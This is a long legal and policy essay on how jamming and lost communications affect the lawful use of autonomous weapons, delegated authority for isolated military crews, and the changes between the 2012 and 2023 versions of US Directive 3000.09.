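People make many of the legal judgments about an autonomous weapon before launch, when they don't know exactly what it will strike. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, considers a hypothetical drone that loiters over a set area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into any it finds. In tests, the drone recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle.

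The 99 percent figure does not measure how often a strike will hit the right target. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, the drone would pick out about 10 of each. In a desert with no buses, this error could not happen. Whether the drone is lawful to use therefore depends heavily on where and when a commander sends it.

Trumbull suggests that the commander could fly the drone only at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. The operator could also program the drone to stay 500 feet away from schools in the area, where buses usually park overnight. In a town, a smaller munition would reduce the harm to people near a real armoured vehicle. Trumbull argues that with these measures, an operator can be confident that the drone won't hit civilian objects or cause excessive harm, even without knowing when or where it will strike.

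Flying at night, when the buses are empty, makes a mistake less deadly but not less likely, and an empty bus is still a civilian object. The 500-foot school limit makes a mistake less likely by keeping the drone away from the buses.

Trumbull's example does not include jamming. Suppose the enemy jams the drone's satellite navigation and datalink, and smoke raises its error rate from one bus in ten to three in ten. The drone falls back on inertial navigation with the small constant acceleration error used earlier, 0.006 metres per second squared. After about 225 seconds, its position estimate would be off by 500 feet (about 152 metres), so a drone whose estimate puts it outside the school limit could be over the car park.

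| Limit set before launch | Does it survive the jamming? |
|---|---|
| Fly only at night | Yes, while the onboard clock is right. Spoofed time could defeat it. |
| Stay 500 feet from schools | No, not beyond about four minutes without another source of position. |
| Carry a smaller munition | Yes. |
| Make no attack more than ten minutes after losing satellite navigation | Yes. It needs only a timer and a way to detect the loss. |
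| Search only an area at least two kilometres from civilian roads and buildings | Yes, for those ten minutes, in which this error adds up to about 1.1 kilometres. |

The jammed drone could still be lawful to use over an empty battlefield at night, with a short time limit and a wide margin, because it would meet almost no buses and its higher error rate would matter little. Over a town, the limits that depend on position would fail, and the commander would have no good basis for expecting the drone to avoid civilian objects. A commander who expects jamming has to consider this before launch, because the legality of the decision depends on what the commander knew or should have known. Sending the drone over the town would then be hard to defend, unless it stops attacking when it can no longer determine its position.

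Time also matters for proportionality. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours and might find a tank in an open field or in a crowded street. Without a working link, nobody can call off an attack in the street, so the commander has to rule out that attack in advance. The ICRC has proposed legal limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapon use, and its proposal is now part of the treaty talks on these weapons.

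### Self-defence

Self-defence matters most for crews whose orders otherwise forbid them to fire, such as an air defence battery at weapons hold, and for forces facing someone their government has not declared hostile. The standing US rules of engagement recognise self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, including force used directly to impede their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force.

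Jamming doesn't fit neatly under either. It can impede a mission, but the definition of a hostile act requires force, and radio interference by itself usually causes no physical damage. Governments around the Baltic have complained for years about interference with satellite navigation, which they blame on Russia, but they have not answered it with force. The effects probably matter more than the method. Jamming a helicopter's navigation in fog to make it crash is much easier to call a use of force.

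Jamming can be evidence of hostile intent. An aircraft that jams a warship's fire-control radar while flying straight at the ship may well be about to attack. Interference that covers half a sea and also affects airliners shows much less about any one aircraft. Even when jamming justifies self-defence, it justifies force only against whoever is responsible for the threat. The transmitter may be a hundred kilometres from the silent track on a crew's screen, and the crew needs some evidence linking the two.

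The Protocol's rule of doubt contains no exception for hostile intent. Schmitt and Schauss recount that delegates rejected an amendment, proposed by Belgium and Britain, under which a person would have lost the presumption of civilian status once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. A person's actions are still evidence of whether he is a civilian, but a crew can't avoid that question just by calling the shot self-defence.

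### Jammers as targets

An army's jammer is almost always a lawful target during a war. It is military equipment, it contributes to military action by disrupting the other side's systems, and destroying it usually brings a definite military advantage. The attacker still has to consider what is around the jammer. Tracing the signal can show roughly where the transmitter is, but not whether it stands on the roof of an apartment building full of families.

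The law is harder to apply when a jammer also serves civilian purposes. Suppose an army mounts one on a mobile phone mast, or makes the mast itself transmit the interference. The mast becomes a military objective for as long as the army uses it this way or plans to use it for military purposes. If the army removes its equipment and plans no further military use, the mast is a civilian object again, and an earlier signal is not enough to justify an attack. The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) does not cover a communications mast, but the attacker must still verify the target. The attacker must also weigh what civilians nearby would lose, arguably including their ability to call an ambulance.

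Some jammers may not be military objectives. A hospital might use one to keep drones away from its roof. If the jammer affects nothing beyond the hospital, it probably contributes nothing to military action. If it also shields an ammunition store next door, it does contribute and may be a military objective.

Civilians might also operate jammers. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone who jams an army's drones to help an assault on that army is probably taking a direct part, but a shopkeeper whose faulty equipment disturbs the same frequency is not.

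Attacking the jammer can also restore the evidence needed to attack the original target, which is one answer to the worry that enemies could protect themselves by jamming.

### Whether the enemy's jamming excuses the attacker

An army has to hold its fire if its opponent's jamming leaves the target in doubt, which may seem unfair. Lawyers have had a similar argument about human shields. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield military targets, but under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions.

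In west Mosul and Raqqa, Islamic State fighters used civilians as shields against the US-led coalition. Flanagan (2022) asks whether the coalition broke its duty to take feasible precautions by failing to adapt how it chose and struck targets. She treats feasibility as flexible, but an enemy's tactics can also make further precautions necessary. An army that knows the enemy is jamming its cameras may need another way to check targets, such as a scout or a different sensor.

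An attacker seems to have less excuse when the enemy jams its signals than when the enemy uses human shields. Using human shields is unlawful, while jamming military signals is generally lawful, and the Protocol lists decoys and misinformation among permitted ruses. If an enemy's crime doesn't release the attacker from its duties, it would be strange if a lawful tactic did. Some lawyers argue that harm to human shields should count for less in the proportionality balance because the defender put them in danger. That argument hardly applies to a lorry driver on an ordinary road whom the attacker has mistaken for a member of a rocket crew.

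The older US *Manual* warned that a presumption of civilian status could encourage defenders to mix with civilians and exploit the attacker's caution, which would put civilians in more danger. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) also warns that the new presumption could endanger civilians and warfighters. This is a serious argument about what the law should be, and it closely resembles the safe-zone argument about jamming. But it doesn't show that the present law lets an attacker ignore doubt when the enemy caused it.

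An army can also respond by changing its weapons, but the changes may require a new legal review. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published in Articles of War by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, discusses an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Troops might want to update the software within hours. But under US Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal approval lapses and the weapon needs a new review. McKee and Colclough want the Army to let lawyers closer to the front carry out some of these reviews. It is an open question whether retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics counts as a substantial change. Letting a drone choose its own targets whenever its link fails would more clearly count as one if the original review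 assumed that an operator would always choose them.

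## Authority given in advance to crews cut off from command

Armies had to decide what an isolated unit may do long before loitering munitions existed. An air defence battery that loses its radios during a raid may have only seconds to act, too little time to get orders by messenger. American doctrine sets out in some detail what the battery commander may do in that situation.

### Three modes of control

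The U.S. Army's air defence manual describes three modes of control, which determine who must approve a shot. Under centralised control, a battery asks a higher headquarters for permission before each engagement, which reduces the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, the battery fires without asking, while headquarters monitors and steps in only to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries from firing at the same target.

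Autonomous operations begin when a unit has lost voice, data link and text chat with its higher headquarters. "Autonomous" here refers to a human crew working alone, not to autonomous weapons. Units are supposed to plan backup channels that don't depend on the main one, so a battery that has lost its data link but can still reach headquarters by voice is not yet autonomous.

The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for what the unit does, including any failure to fire. But the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons control status and any earlier directives still apply, so a battery that was at weapons tight when its radios failed stays at weapons tight.

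Losing contact therefore changes who decides to fire, but not how sure that person must be that the target is hostile. Suppose a battery at weapons tight, under centralised control, sees an aircraft approaching. It would normally report the track and wait for orders. If its radios fail, the battery commander may fire, but only if the track meets the existing criteria for a hostile aircraft, because the loss of contact is not evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

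A battery at weapons hold that loses contact can fire only in self-defence, because it can no longer receive an order to fire. A battery at weapons free may keep firing, and headquarters cannot send it the emergency "hold fire" order. Commanders declare each status for a particular area and time, so a battery's orders need to cover what happens if that time runs out while it is out of contact.

Losing contact with command changes little for some units, such as Avenger teams. They often face small drones that give them no time to ask permission, so they usually fire on visual identification and standing orders anyway. Patriot crews normally engage aircraft on orders sent by voice or data link. When those orders stop, the Patriot commander has to decide whether to engage.

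Crews may fire in self-defence in every mode and at every status. The manual requires commanders at all levels to do whatever is necessary to protect their forces from air attack. If that right lapsed when the link failed, an enemy could stop a battery from firing by jamming its radios, then bomb it. A crew under attack has little time to ask for permission, and it can often see the attack better than its headquarters can. But it can still be wrong. In 2020, an Iranian unit out of contact with its command mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752.

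### Conditions-based authority

A commander who expects to lose contact can delegate more authority than the standing rules do. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) uses the term "conditions-based authorities" for powers, often time-limited, that commanders write into approved plans and subordinates may use once a stated condition occurs. The definition doesn't list conditions, but lost communications is an obvious one. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) tells commanders to expect dispersed units to lose contact and to settle those units' authorities before operations begin.

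Authority given in advance can cover routine decisions, such as how long a mechanic works. Walker and Blice, in *Conditions-based authority empowers Airmen*, describe an aircraft maintenance group in Hawaii where the commander may be the only person who can decide this. If the commander is elsewhere during an exercise or a contingency, designated people on the spot may now decide. For the defence of air bases, the U.S. Air Force has the area air defence commander set conditions and limits within which lower control centres may use that commander's authority, depending on the threat level and the complexity of the engagements.

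A conditions-based order for a missile battery might let its commander declare tracks hostile inside one sector until 6 a.m. if voice, data link and chat have all been down for five minutes and the last air raid warning was red (an attack is imminent or under way). A higher headquarters normally keeps the authority to identify tracks, and the Army manual's description of autonomous operations leaves open whether a crew that is cut off gains it. The order would settle that. The crew can check both conditions for itself, but an enemy can cause the first by jamming. The sector and time limit restrict the damage if the crew is cut off and no raid is coming.

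Air Force doctrine warns that subordinates given too little authority may exceed it, and that delegating too much may produce "chaotic, uncoordinated operations". For now, the Air Force prefers centralised control when it can maintain it.

### Mission command

Under the broader idea of mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, though Western armies apply it in quite different ways.

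The Air Force often cites Brad Webb as an example. He was an officer on the American east coast with seven special operations helicopters on 11 September 2001. For the next week, his crews worked from the order "go help Americans", flying medical and rescue teams to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon without asking headquarters for more guidance.

Such a short order can work for a rescue, but it would not specify which aircraft a missile battery may shoot down. The U.S. Air Force says that mission command is not a command authority. It doesn't let subordinates make decisions their superiors have kept for themselves. Mission command helps an isolated crew decide how to use the powers it already has, whereas a conditions-based order can give the crew a new power.

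Suppose a battery is authorised to engage any hostile drone in its sector, and its commander has told the crew that the purpose is to protect a bridge. The battery has two missiles left. The crew could lawfully fire at a reconnaissance drone passing ten kilometres away, but because they understand the purpose, they might save the missiles for drones heading towards the bridge.

The U.S. Air Force criticises recent operations for treating delegation as a set of conditional permissions, "if this, then you can do that". It wants subordinates to have more latitude, because a list of permitted responses covers only situations that somebody anticipated.

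### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. Without this authority, a Soviet strike on Washington might have prevented retaliation, which would have made such a strike more tempting. But it also increased the risk that a commander would start a nuclear war because of a false warning.

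Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. From the 1960s, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks. These stop a crew from using a weapon on its own initiative, but they also stop it from using one when the president wants it to and the code fails to arrive. American missile submarines didn't have such locks during the Cold War, partly because a submerged boat is hard to reach. Their crews could physically launch without an order but had no authority to do so.

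The Air Force considers nuclear operations unsuited to decentralised execution because they require consistency and uniformity. According to its doctrine, Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, took the same centralised, uniform approach to a conventional campaign in December 1972, when its headquarters in Nebraska planned most of the B-52 raids on North Vietnam. The headquarters sent bombers towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude in successive attacks, and disregarded what returning crews had learned. North Vietnam shot down or damaged 24 B-52s.

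A mistaken nuclear launch is so much worse than a missed one that preventing it usually deserves more weight than ensuring that crews can fire. The risks are more evenly balanced for an air defence battery, which may kill a friendly pilot by firing or lose a whole airfield by waiting.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. According to accounts from former Soviet officers, a crew in a bunker could send the launch order only if all three conditions were met: the leadership had activated the system, contact with the General Staff had been lost, and sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

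### Lost orders and lost evidence

Perimeter's requirements distinguish between loss of communications and loss of sensors, either of which jamming can cause. A crew that loses contact with command may still see its targets perfectly well, and an order signed days earlier can give it the authority to act. Such an order doesn't help a crew that has lost its sensors, because the crew lacks the evidence it needs to carry out the order and the commander couldn't have known in advance what the radar would show.

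A NATO air mission in Bosnia failed in March 1994 after slow approval was followed by difficulty finding the targets. Bosnian Serb artillery was shelling French peacekeepers near Bihać. NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes, but the UN secretary-general's special representative spent hours seeking a political solution before approving a strike. By then the aircraft had trouble finding the targets again, weather and communications caused more delay, and the strike never took place. Air Force doctrine describes the mission as a lesson in the consequences of keeping authority at too high a level. An advance order to hit any guns shelling the peacekeepers could have removed the delay in approval, but it would not have helped a pilot find the guns at midnight.

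| | The crew's own sensors work | The enemy jams the crew's sensors |
|---|---|---|
| **Headquarters can reach the crew** | The crew reports what it sees and receives orders. | Headquarters may be able to identify the target with other sensors. |
| **Headquarters can't reach the crew** | Advance delegation lets the crew act on what it sees. | Advance delegation gives the crew authority but few grounds for using it. |

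When the radios fail, an Avenger team that identifies aircraft by eye keeps most of the evidence it needs to identify them, but a Patriot crew that depends on headquarters for identification loses much of that evidence along with its orders.

Delegating more authority can make the loss of evidence more dangerous. One of the Army manual's example criteria for declaring an aircraft hostile is that it does not provide a proper friendly code. If jamming blocks the replies, every friendly aircraft in range meets that criterion. A crew with full authority to apply it could then shoot down friendly aircraft while following its orders.

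*Distributed Judgment* (Mitchell Institute, 2026), a paper from an American airpower think tank, proposes that the US Air Force share information as widely as possible but leave more decisions to subordinate commanders. This would help a crew that has a recent picture of the battle when its link fails, but in air defence that picture is soon out of date. According to an earlier Mitchell Institute paper, Russian jamming forced Ukrainian units back to voice and couriers. A courier can deliver an order that is good for an hour, but a radar track would be useless by the time the courier arrived.

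The same paper reports that even a temporary loss of sensor feeds led to hesitation and delay. That is a military disadvantage, but hesitation may be correct when a crew can't tell what it is shooting at. Air Force doctrine on mission command allows commanders to keep authority when subordinates lack the information needed to decide, but notes that doing so can increase the risk when the flow of information breaks down. Jamming that blocks both orders and evidence therefore gives a commander reasons both to delegate authority and to keep it.

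### Encoding a commander's intent

Recent proposals would give machines orders similar to those that isolated crews receive. In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute, US Army intelligence officer Matthew Corbett writes that today's autonomous systems follow a rigid mission plan and can't change their tasks when the mission changes. Corbett proposes loading them with "key tasks", the part of a commander's intent that lists what a force must do to succeed.

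In Corbett's example, a ground unit sends drones to find enemy equipment for its artillery. Jamming cuts the control links, and the drones switch to their stored tasks. They fly to a series of search areas and use image recognition to look for items on a list of important targets. If satellite navigation fails too, they estimate their position from motion sensors and a map they build of their surroundings. When a drone finds a match, it calculates the target's coordinates and flies back towards its operator until the link returns. It then sends the coordinates and receives a new task.

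When Corbett's drone is cut off from command, it still has its own evidence, which it brings back to people who can decide what to do. The drone itself doesn't attack anything. The weak point is the quality of the evidence, because artillery will fire at the position the drone reports even if a navigation error has made it wrong. Corbett also found no single military drone with all the necessary abilities, and CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet fielded a drone that could do the whole job from a stated goal, though Russia's V2U came closest.

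Petraeus (a retired American general) and Flanagan go further in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They expect whole formations of machines to fight without contact, and argue that the side that waits for human approval will lose. Commanders would specify permitted targets, boundaries, time limits, prohibited actions and when to abort. For example, the machines might be allowed to strike armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but need a person's confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Commanders would also have to say what a machine should do in situations they had not anticipated.

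Under that rule, a jammed machine near a hospital can't get confirmation and has to hold its fire. But if its position estimate has drifted, as with Trumbull's drone near the schools, it may not detect that it is near the hospital. The stored order is then intact, but the machine is applying it using the wrong position.

There is little combat evidence on such formations. Petraeus and Flanagan say that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes. They also describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 that used only unmanned systems and lost none to jamming. But pilots controlled those machines and coordinated them by watching shared video, so the assault is good evidence for unmanned systems with working links but little evidence of how they would perform on stored instructions.

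Navies already use a simpler form of advance instruction. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* cites Aegis warships, whose commanders choose beforehand among programmed responses to different threats and don't approve every intercept. The institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes how developers can turn legal rules into map boundaries and abort mechanisms. The US directive on autonomous weapons once barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing their communications link, which would have ruled out some of these ideas for those weapons.

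The proposals use the language of mission command, but the software they describe would apply something closer to conditions-based authority. A list of permitted targets, boundaries and abort rules sets out in detail what the weapon may do under which conditions. This may be the right choice, because commanders can test and review a list before launch, and few would want a weapon to reinterpret its limits while nobody can reach it.

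Self-defence is harder to extend to weapons without crews. A battery may always defend itself because its crew's lives are at stake, but a loitering munition has no crew. An automatic gun that protects a ship still has lives to defend, because the people aboard remain at risk when the link to headquarters fails.

### What a crew can notice

Cherry and Johnson's *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) compares an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines. Each has a goal, can choose how to achieve it, and must stay within limits set in advance. The comparison works well while events go roughly as the commander expected.

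Authority given in advance works less well when the situation changes in a way the orders did not cover. Under Air Force doctrine, people should use "disciplined initiative" when their orders no longer fit. Suppose a munition may strike enemy armoured vehicles in a corridor until noon. At 11 a.m. friendly troops capture two of those vehicles and start driving them back to their own lines. The vehicles still match the authorised type, place and time, and they are far from any hospital, so the munition's software would not prevent a strike. A soldier watching the same road might notice a friendly flag on the turret, or wonder why the vehicles are driving the wrong way.

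Designers could add a rule about flags or direction of travel once they had thought of the problem. They could also tell the software to stop when a picture looks unfamiliar, but these vehicles look familiar. An instruction for unanticipated conditions helps only if the machine can detect that it is in them.

People don't always notice either. The crew of the USS Gettysburg did not realise that its data network had been down. A Patriot crew inside a control van sees symbols on a screen, and might have no more chance of spotting a flag than the munition does. The advantage of human judgement therefore depends on what people can see and how much time they have. Hepworth and colleagues similarly answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command, because much depends on the machine's task and its role alongside people.

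A crew can also look for information that nobody planned to send. It might try a neighbouring unit's radio, question a passing driver or send someone up a hill with binoculars. The munition over the corridor can search only with the sensors and tasks it was given before launch. To spare the captured vehicles, it would probably need a message from the troops inside them, but the enemy is jamming the link.

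## What autonomy policies say about jamming and lost links

The first version of Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012, had a specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It required engineers to design these weapons so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they did not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not already chosen. The January 2023 version does not state this requirement.

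### The 2012 rule

The old rule limited what a drone could do after losing its link, but still allowed it to strike a target the operator had already selected, such as a lorry. The rule did not require the drone to check whether the operator still wanted the attack.

The rule covered only communications problems, so it did not apply to a drone with a working link but a spoofed position or a camera obscured by smoke. It applied only to unmanned platforms, which excluded missiles fired from piloted aircraft. It also excluded autonomous weapons.

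The rule was less absolute than its wording suggests, because it appeared in a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process. Three senior officials had to approve any weapon outside the list before formal development, and again before fielding. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link would apparently have needed those approvals, or a waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense in cases of urgent military need.

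The rule's effect is hard to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to undergo the senior review. Asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

### Why the sentence disappeared

Officials and experts explained many of the 2023 changes, but their main published accounts don't give a reason for this deletion. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, went through the new text paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* without mentioning it. Human Rights Watch, which was looking for signs that the policy had loosened, doesn't mention it either.

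An unnamed official did explain some other edits to campaigners, saying the department had removed the word "control" from one passage for "technical accuracy" and changed "shall" to "will" to follow its style guide. Garamone's official news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, describes the core of the policy as unchanged. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise considers the revision more an attempt at clarity than a change of substance.

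*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, as saying that every change responded to at least one question about the original. If so, somebody had probably asked about the lost-link sentence or the paragraph around it, but the remark doesn't identify the question.

The department may have made the deletion because it wanted drones to keep fighting when jammed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes the war in Ukraine as part of the background to the update, because it had shown how electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. But Horowitz does not connect this to the deletion, and in 2023 told reporters that the changes were relatively minor.

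The drafters may instead have thought the sentence was redundant. This is probably the better explanation, because the new text covers most of the same weapons in a different way.

### Whether the definition does the same work

Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended to function autonomously. For example, a drone might attack lorries that its operator selects but be designed to choose a new lorry itself when the link fails. That fallback is an autonomous mode, so the drone needs senior review, as it apparently did under the 2012 rule.

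The new text narrows what counts as an operator's choice of target. Both versions let an operator select a "specific target group", but the 2012 version didn't define the term. A manufacturer could have argued that an operator who chose "enemy tanks in this valley" had selected a group, so a jammed drone could attack any tank it found there. The Department of Defense now excludes general classes and specific types of target, such as a particular model of tank, from the term. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision.

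A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. If the link works, an operator can look at each tank and decide. If the enemy has jammed the link, the software has to determine whether a tank behind a barn belonged to the original formation, and neither version of the directive settles whether the software may make that decision.

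The 2023 text is weaker when a drone could choose its own targets but isn't supposed to. The 2012 rule required a design that stopped the drone from choosing targets after it lost its link. The 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, and Just Security points out that doctrine and policy alone keep some capable weapons in the semi-autonomous category. A drone might therefore qualify as semi-autonomous because its manual forbids the autonomous mode, even if its software allows it.

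A strict reviewer could still treat the unlocked capability as an intended mode. Both versions also require senior commanders to ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside its approved category without permission. But an operator who has lost contact with a drone can't enforce rules on its use, which is presumably why the old rule covered the weapon's design.

The deletion also matters for accidents. Suppose smoke hides the chosen lorry while the link is down, and the tracking software switches to a bus beside it. The 2012 rule specifically required a design that prevented this. Under the 2023 text, only the general duty to minimise failures covers it.

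| After the link is lost | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| A drone finishes its attack on a lorry the operator chose | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| A drone is designed to choose a new lorry | Senior approval, apparently | Senior approval |
| A drone could choose a new lorry, but only its manual forbids this | The design has to prevent it | Open to argument |
| A drone may attack any tank of a model that the operator named | Unclear, because "specific target group" had no definition | Senior approval |

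The revision also replaced "human operator" with "operator". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that this could eventually let one machine act as the operator of another. If so, a jammed drone might attack a target chosen by command software and still count as semi-autonomous. That reading seems strained because the directive defines an operator as "a person", but the article argues that "person" can legally include a company, which could make its decisions through AI.

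### Defensive weapons with a distant operator

The 2023 revision expanded what the department may field without senior review for some defensive weapons. Both versions exempt certain supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. Scharre explains that the 2012 version required people to be at the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts networked defence, in which the weapon can be away from the people supervising it.

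If the network fails, the distant operator can't see what is happening or give orders, and there may be nobody beside the weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the new rule still allows the weapon to fire. The rule could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also lead to deaths if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon may contradict this permissive reading. Such a weapon must be designed to let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. Read strictly, this means the designer has to provide some way to intervene when the main link fails, such as a backup channel or a guard with a switch. The directive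 doesn't say this explicitly, and a backup channel might be jammed too.

Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against equipment. It isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies, has an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and wanders near enemy tanks. The robot could fight the tanks, which have people inside, even if the department hadn't sought senior approval for the cannon.

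### What the 2023 text requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this requirement without a working link. Horowitz gives the example of an air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to search for its target where communications are impossible, so nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz considers the requirement met because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator decided to fire. By that reasoning, jamming a weapon's datalink in flight doesn't remove the human judgment, because people exercised it before launch.

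The department also has to test weapons enough to have "sufficient confidence" that they will function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Jamming is an obvious countermeasure, so testing only with perfect radio and satellite reception would not be enough. The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. It required measures that would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, and both Scharre and Human Rights Watch regard "sufficient confidence" as a weaker standard.

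"As anticipated" leaves open what the weapon should do. A jammed munition meets the requirement if it does what its designers intended, whether that is flying home or continuing its attack. The requirement makes the weapon's behaviour more predictable, but it does not specify whether the weapon's permissions should shrink.

The requirement to end an engagement comes closer to addressing jamming and lost links. A weapon must complete engagements within a time frame, a geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints that are consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version included only the time constraint. Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and area.

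A munition that has lost its link can't obtain more input, so it has to terminate any engagement that it can't complete within its limits. Losing the link does not by itself require termination, because a munition with a clear view of its target and a reliable position might still be able to stay within every limit. A commander who wants a lost link to end the attack can make a working link one of the operational constraints.

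The duty is harder to apply when position is uncertain. Suppose a loitering munition lost satellite navigation ten minutes ago and has the same small acceleration error as the drone in the school bus example. Its position estimate may be wrong by about 1.1 kilometres, so it may be outside the approved area even though the software places it 800 metres inside. A cautious designer would make it terminate the engagement, because there is no way to confirm that it can comply. Another might let it continue until the estimated position crosses the boundary. The directive doesn't specify which approach to use.

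A spoofed munition might not terminate, because its software has a precise but false position well inside the area. The directive requires designers to make AI-enabled weapons resilient to "adversarial attacks and spoofing", but doesn't specify what a weapon should do if that resilience fails.

"Terminate" also doesn't specify the minimum a munition must do when jamming degrades its systems or cuts its link. The munition could return home, keep tracking the target, crash in an empty field or circle until the link comes back. These options differ in what they reveal to the enemy and in how easily the attack can resume.

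### Testing the changes between modes

The directive's rules on software testing include a concept similar to a permission state. Both versions use the term "operating state" for a variable or set of variables that reflects a system's status. A "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move from one operating state to another. A rule that removes a munition's permission to strike when its link fails could be one entry in this matrix.

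If engineers change the software after initial operational testing, testers must look for new operating states and other relevant changes. The Pentagon's testing office can order tests of each new or revised state. A change to the transition matrix may require new tests of the whole system.

This can become a large job. If a weapon's software records whether its link, target picture, position and time are each reliable, there are 16 possible combinations and 240 possible moves from one to another. Many will lead to the same permissions, so engineers can group them, but they still have to consider unusual sequences. For example, the link might return while the position is still false, and an operator might then approve a strike at the wrong place.

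New enemy jamming may also require more tests, even if the weapon hasn't changed, because the military services have to watch for changes in the operational environment and decide when to test again. The directive requires a new senior review when a modified version of an approved weapon faces substantially different countermeasures, but that doesn't clearly cover an unmodified weapon facing a new jammer.

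### Failure and never engaging

The 2012 version of the directive already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. In 2023 the department added an explanation of what it means to minimise failure.

Under the new wording, designers must make unintended engagements rare and limited enough to be acceptable while the weapon still does its job. They don't have to achieve the lowest possible risk. The directive therefore does not require a weapon to lose all permission to fire at the first sign of interference, although that design would carry very little risk of unintended engagements.

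Suppose the department tests two versions of a munition in 100 jammed flights each. The first never fires. The second destroys 60 rocket launchers and hits two lorries. The department need not choose the first version, even though it has the better safety record. The second is acceptable only if two mistakes in 62 strikes is a tolerable error rate, and the directive gives no figure for that. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

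Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be the right result for a weapon that operates without meaningful human control or targets people. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* acknowledges that the sentence could be read as accepting more risk, but argues that it sets a higher bar than before. It says the law already allows for honest and reasonable accidents, while the directive now allows only those within acceptable levels. That argument would be more convincing if the department had published the levels. The sentence also can't override the law on doubt, because another paragraph of the directive requires everyone who uses these weapons to follow the law of war.

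Human Rights Watch also worries that the new definition of an unintended engagement could leave out harm to bystanders near a real target. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't intend to target, and the current one replaces that phrase with "against". The official who briefed campaigners said the change was meant to broaden the definition.

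This matters for weapons that lose accuracy under jamming. A bomb that lands 30 metres from its aim point might destroy a house that nobody targeted. The rest of the definition probably covers that case, because both versions include unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The concern is stronger for harm that those standards allow.

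### The revision ordered in 2026

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. It also required a review every year after that, according to CSIS.

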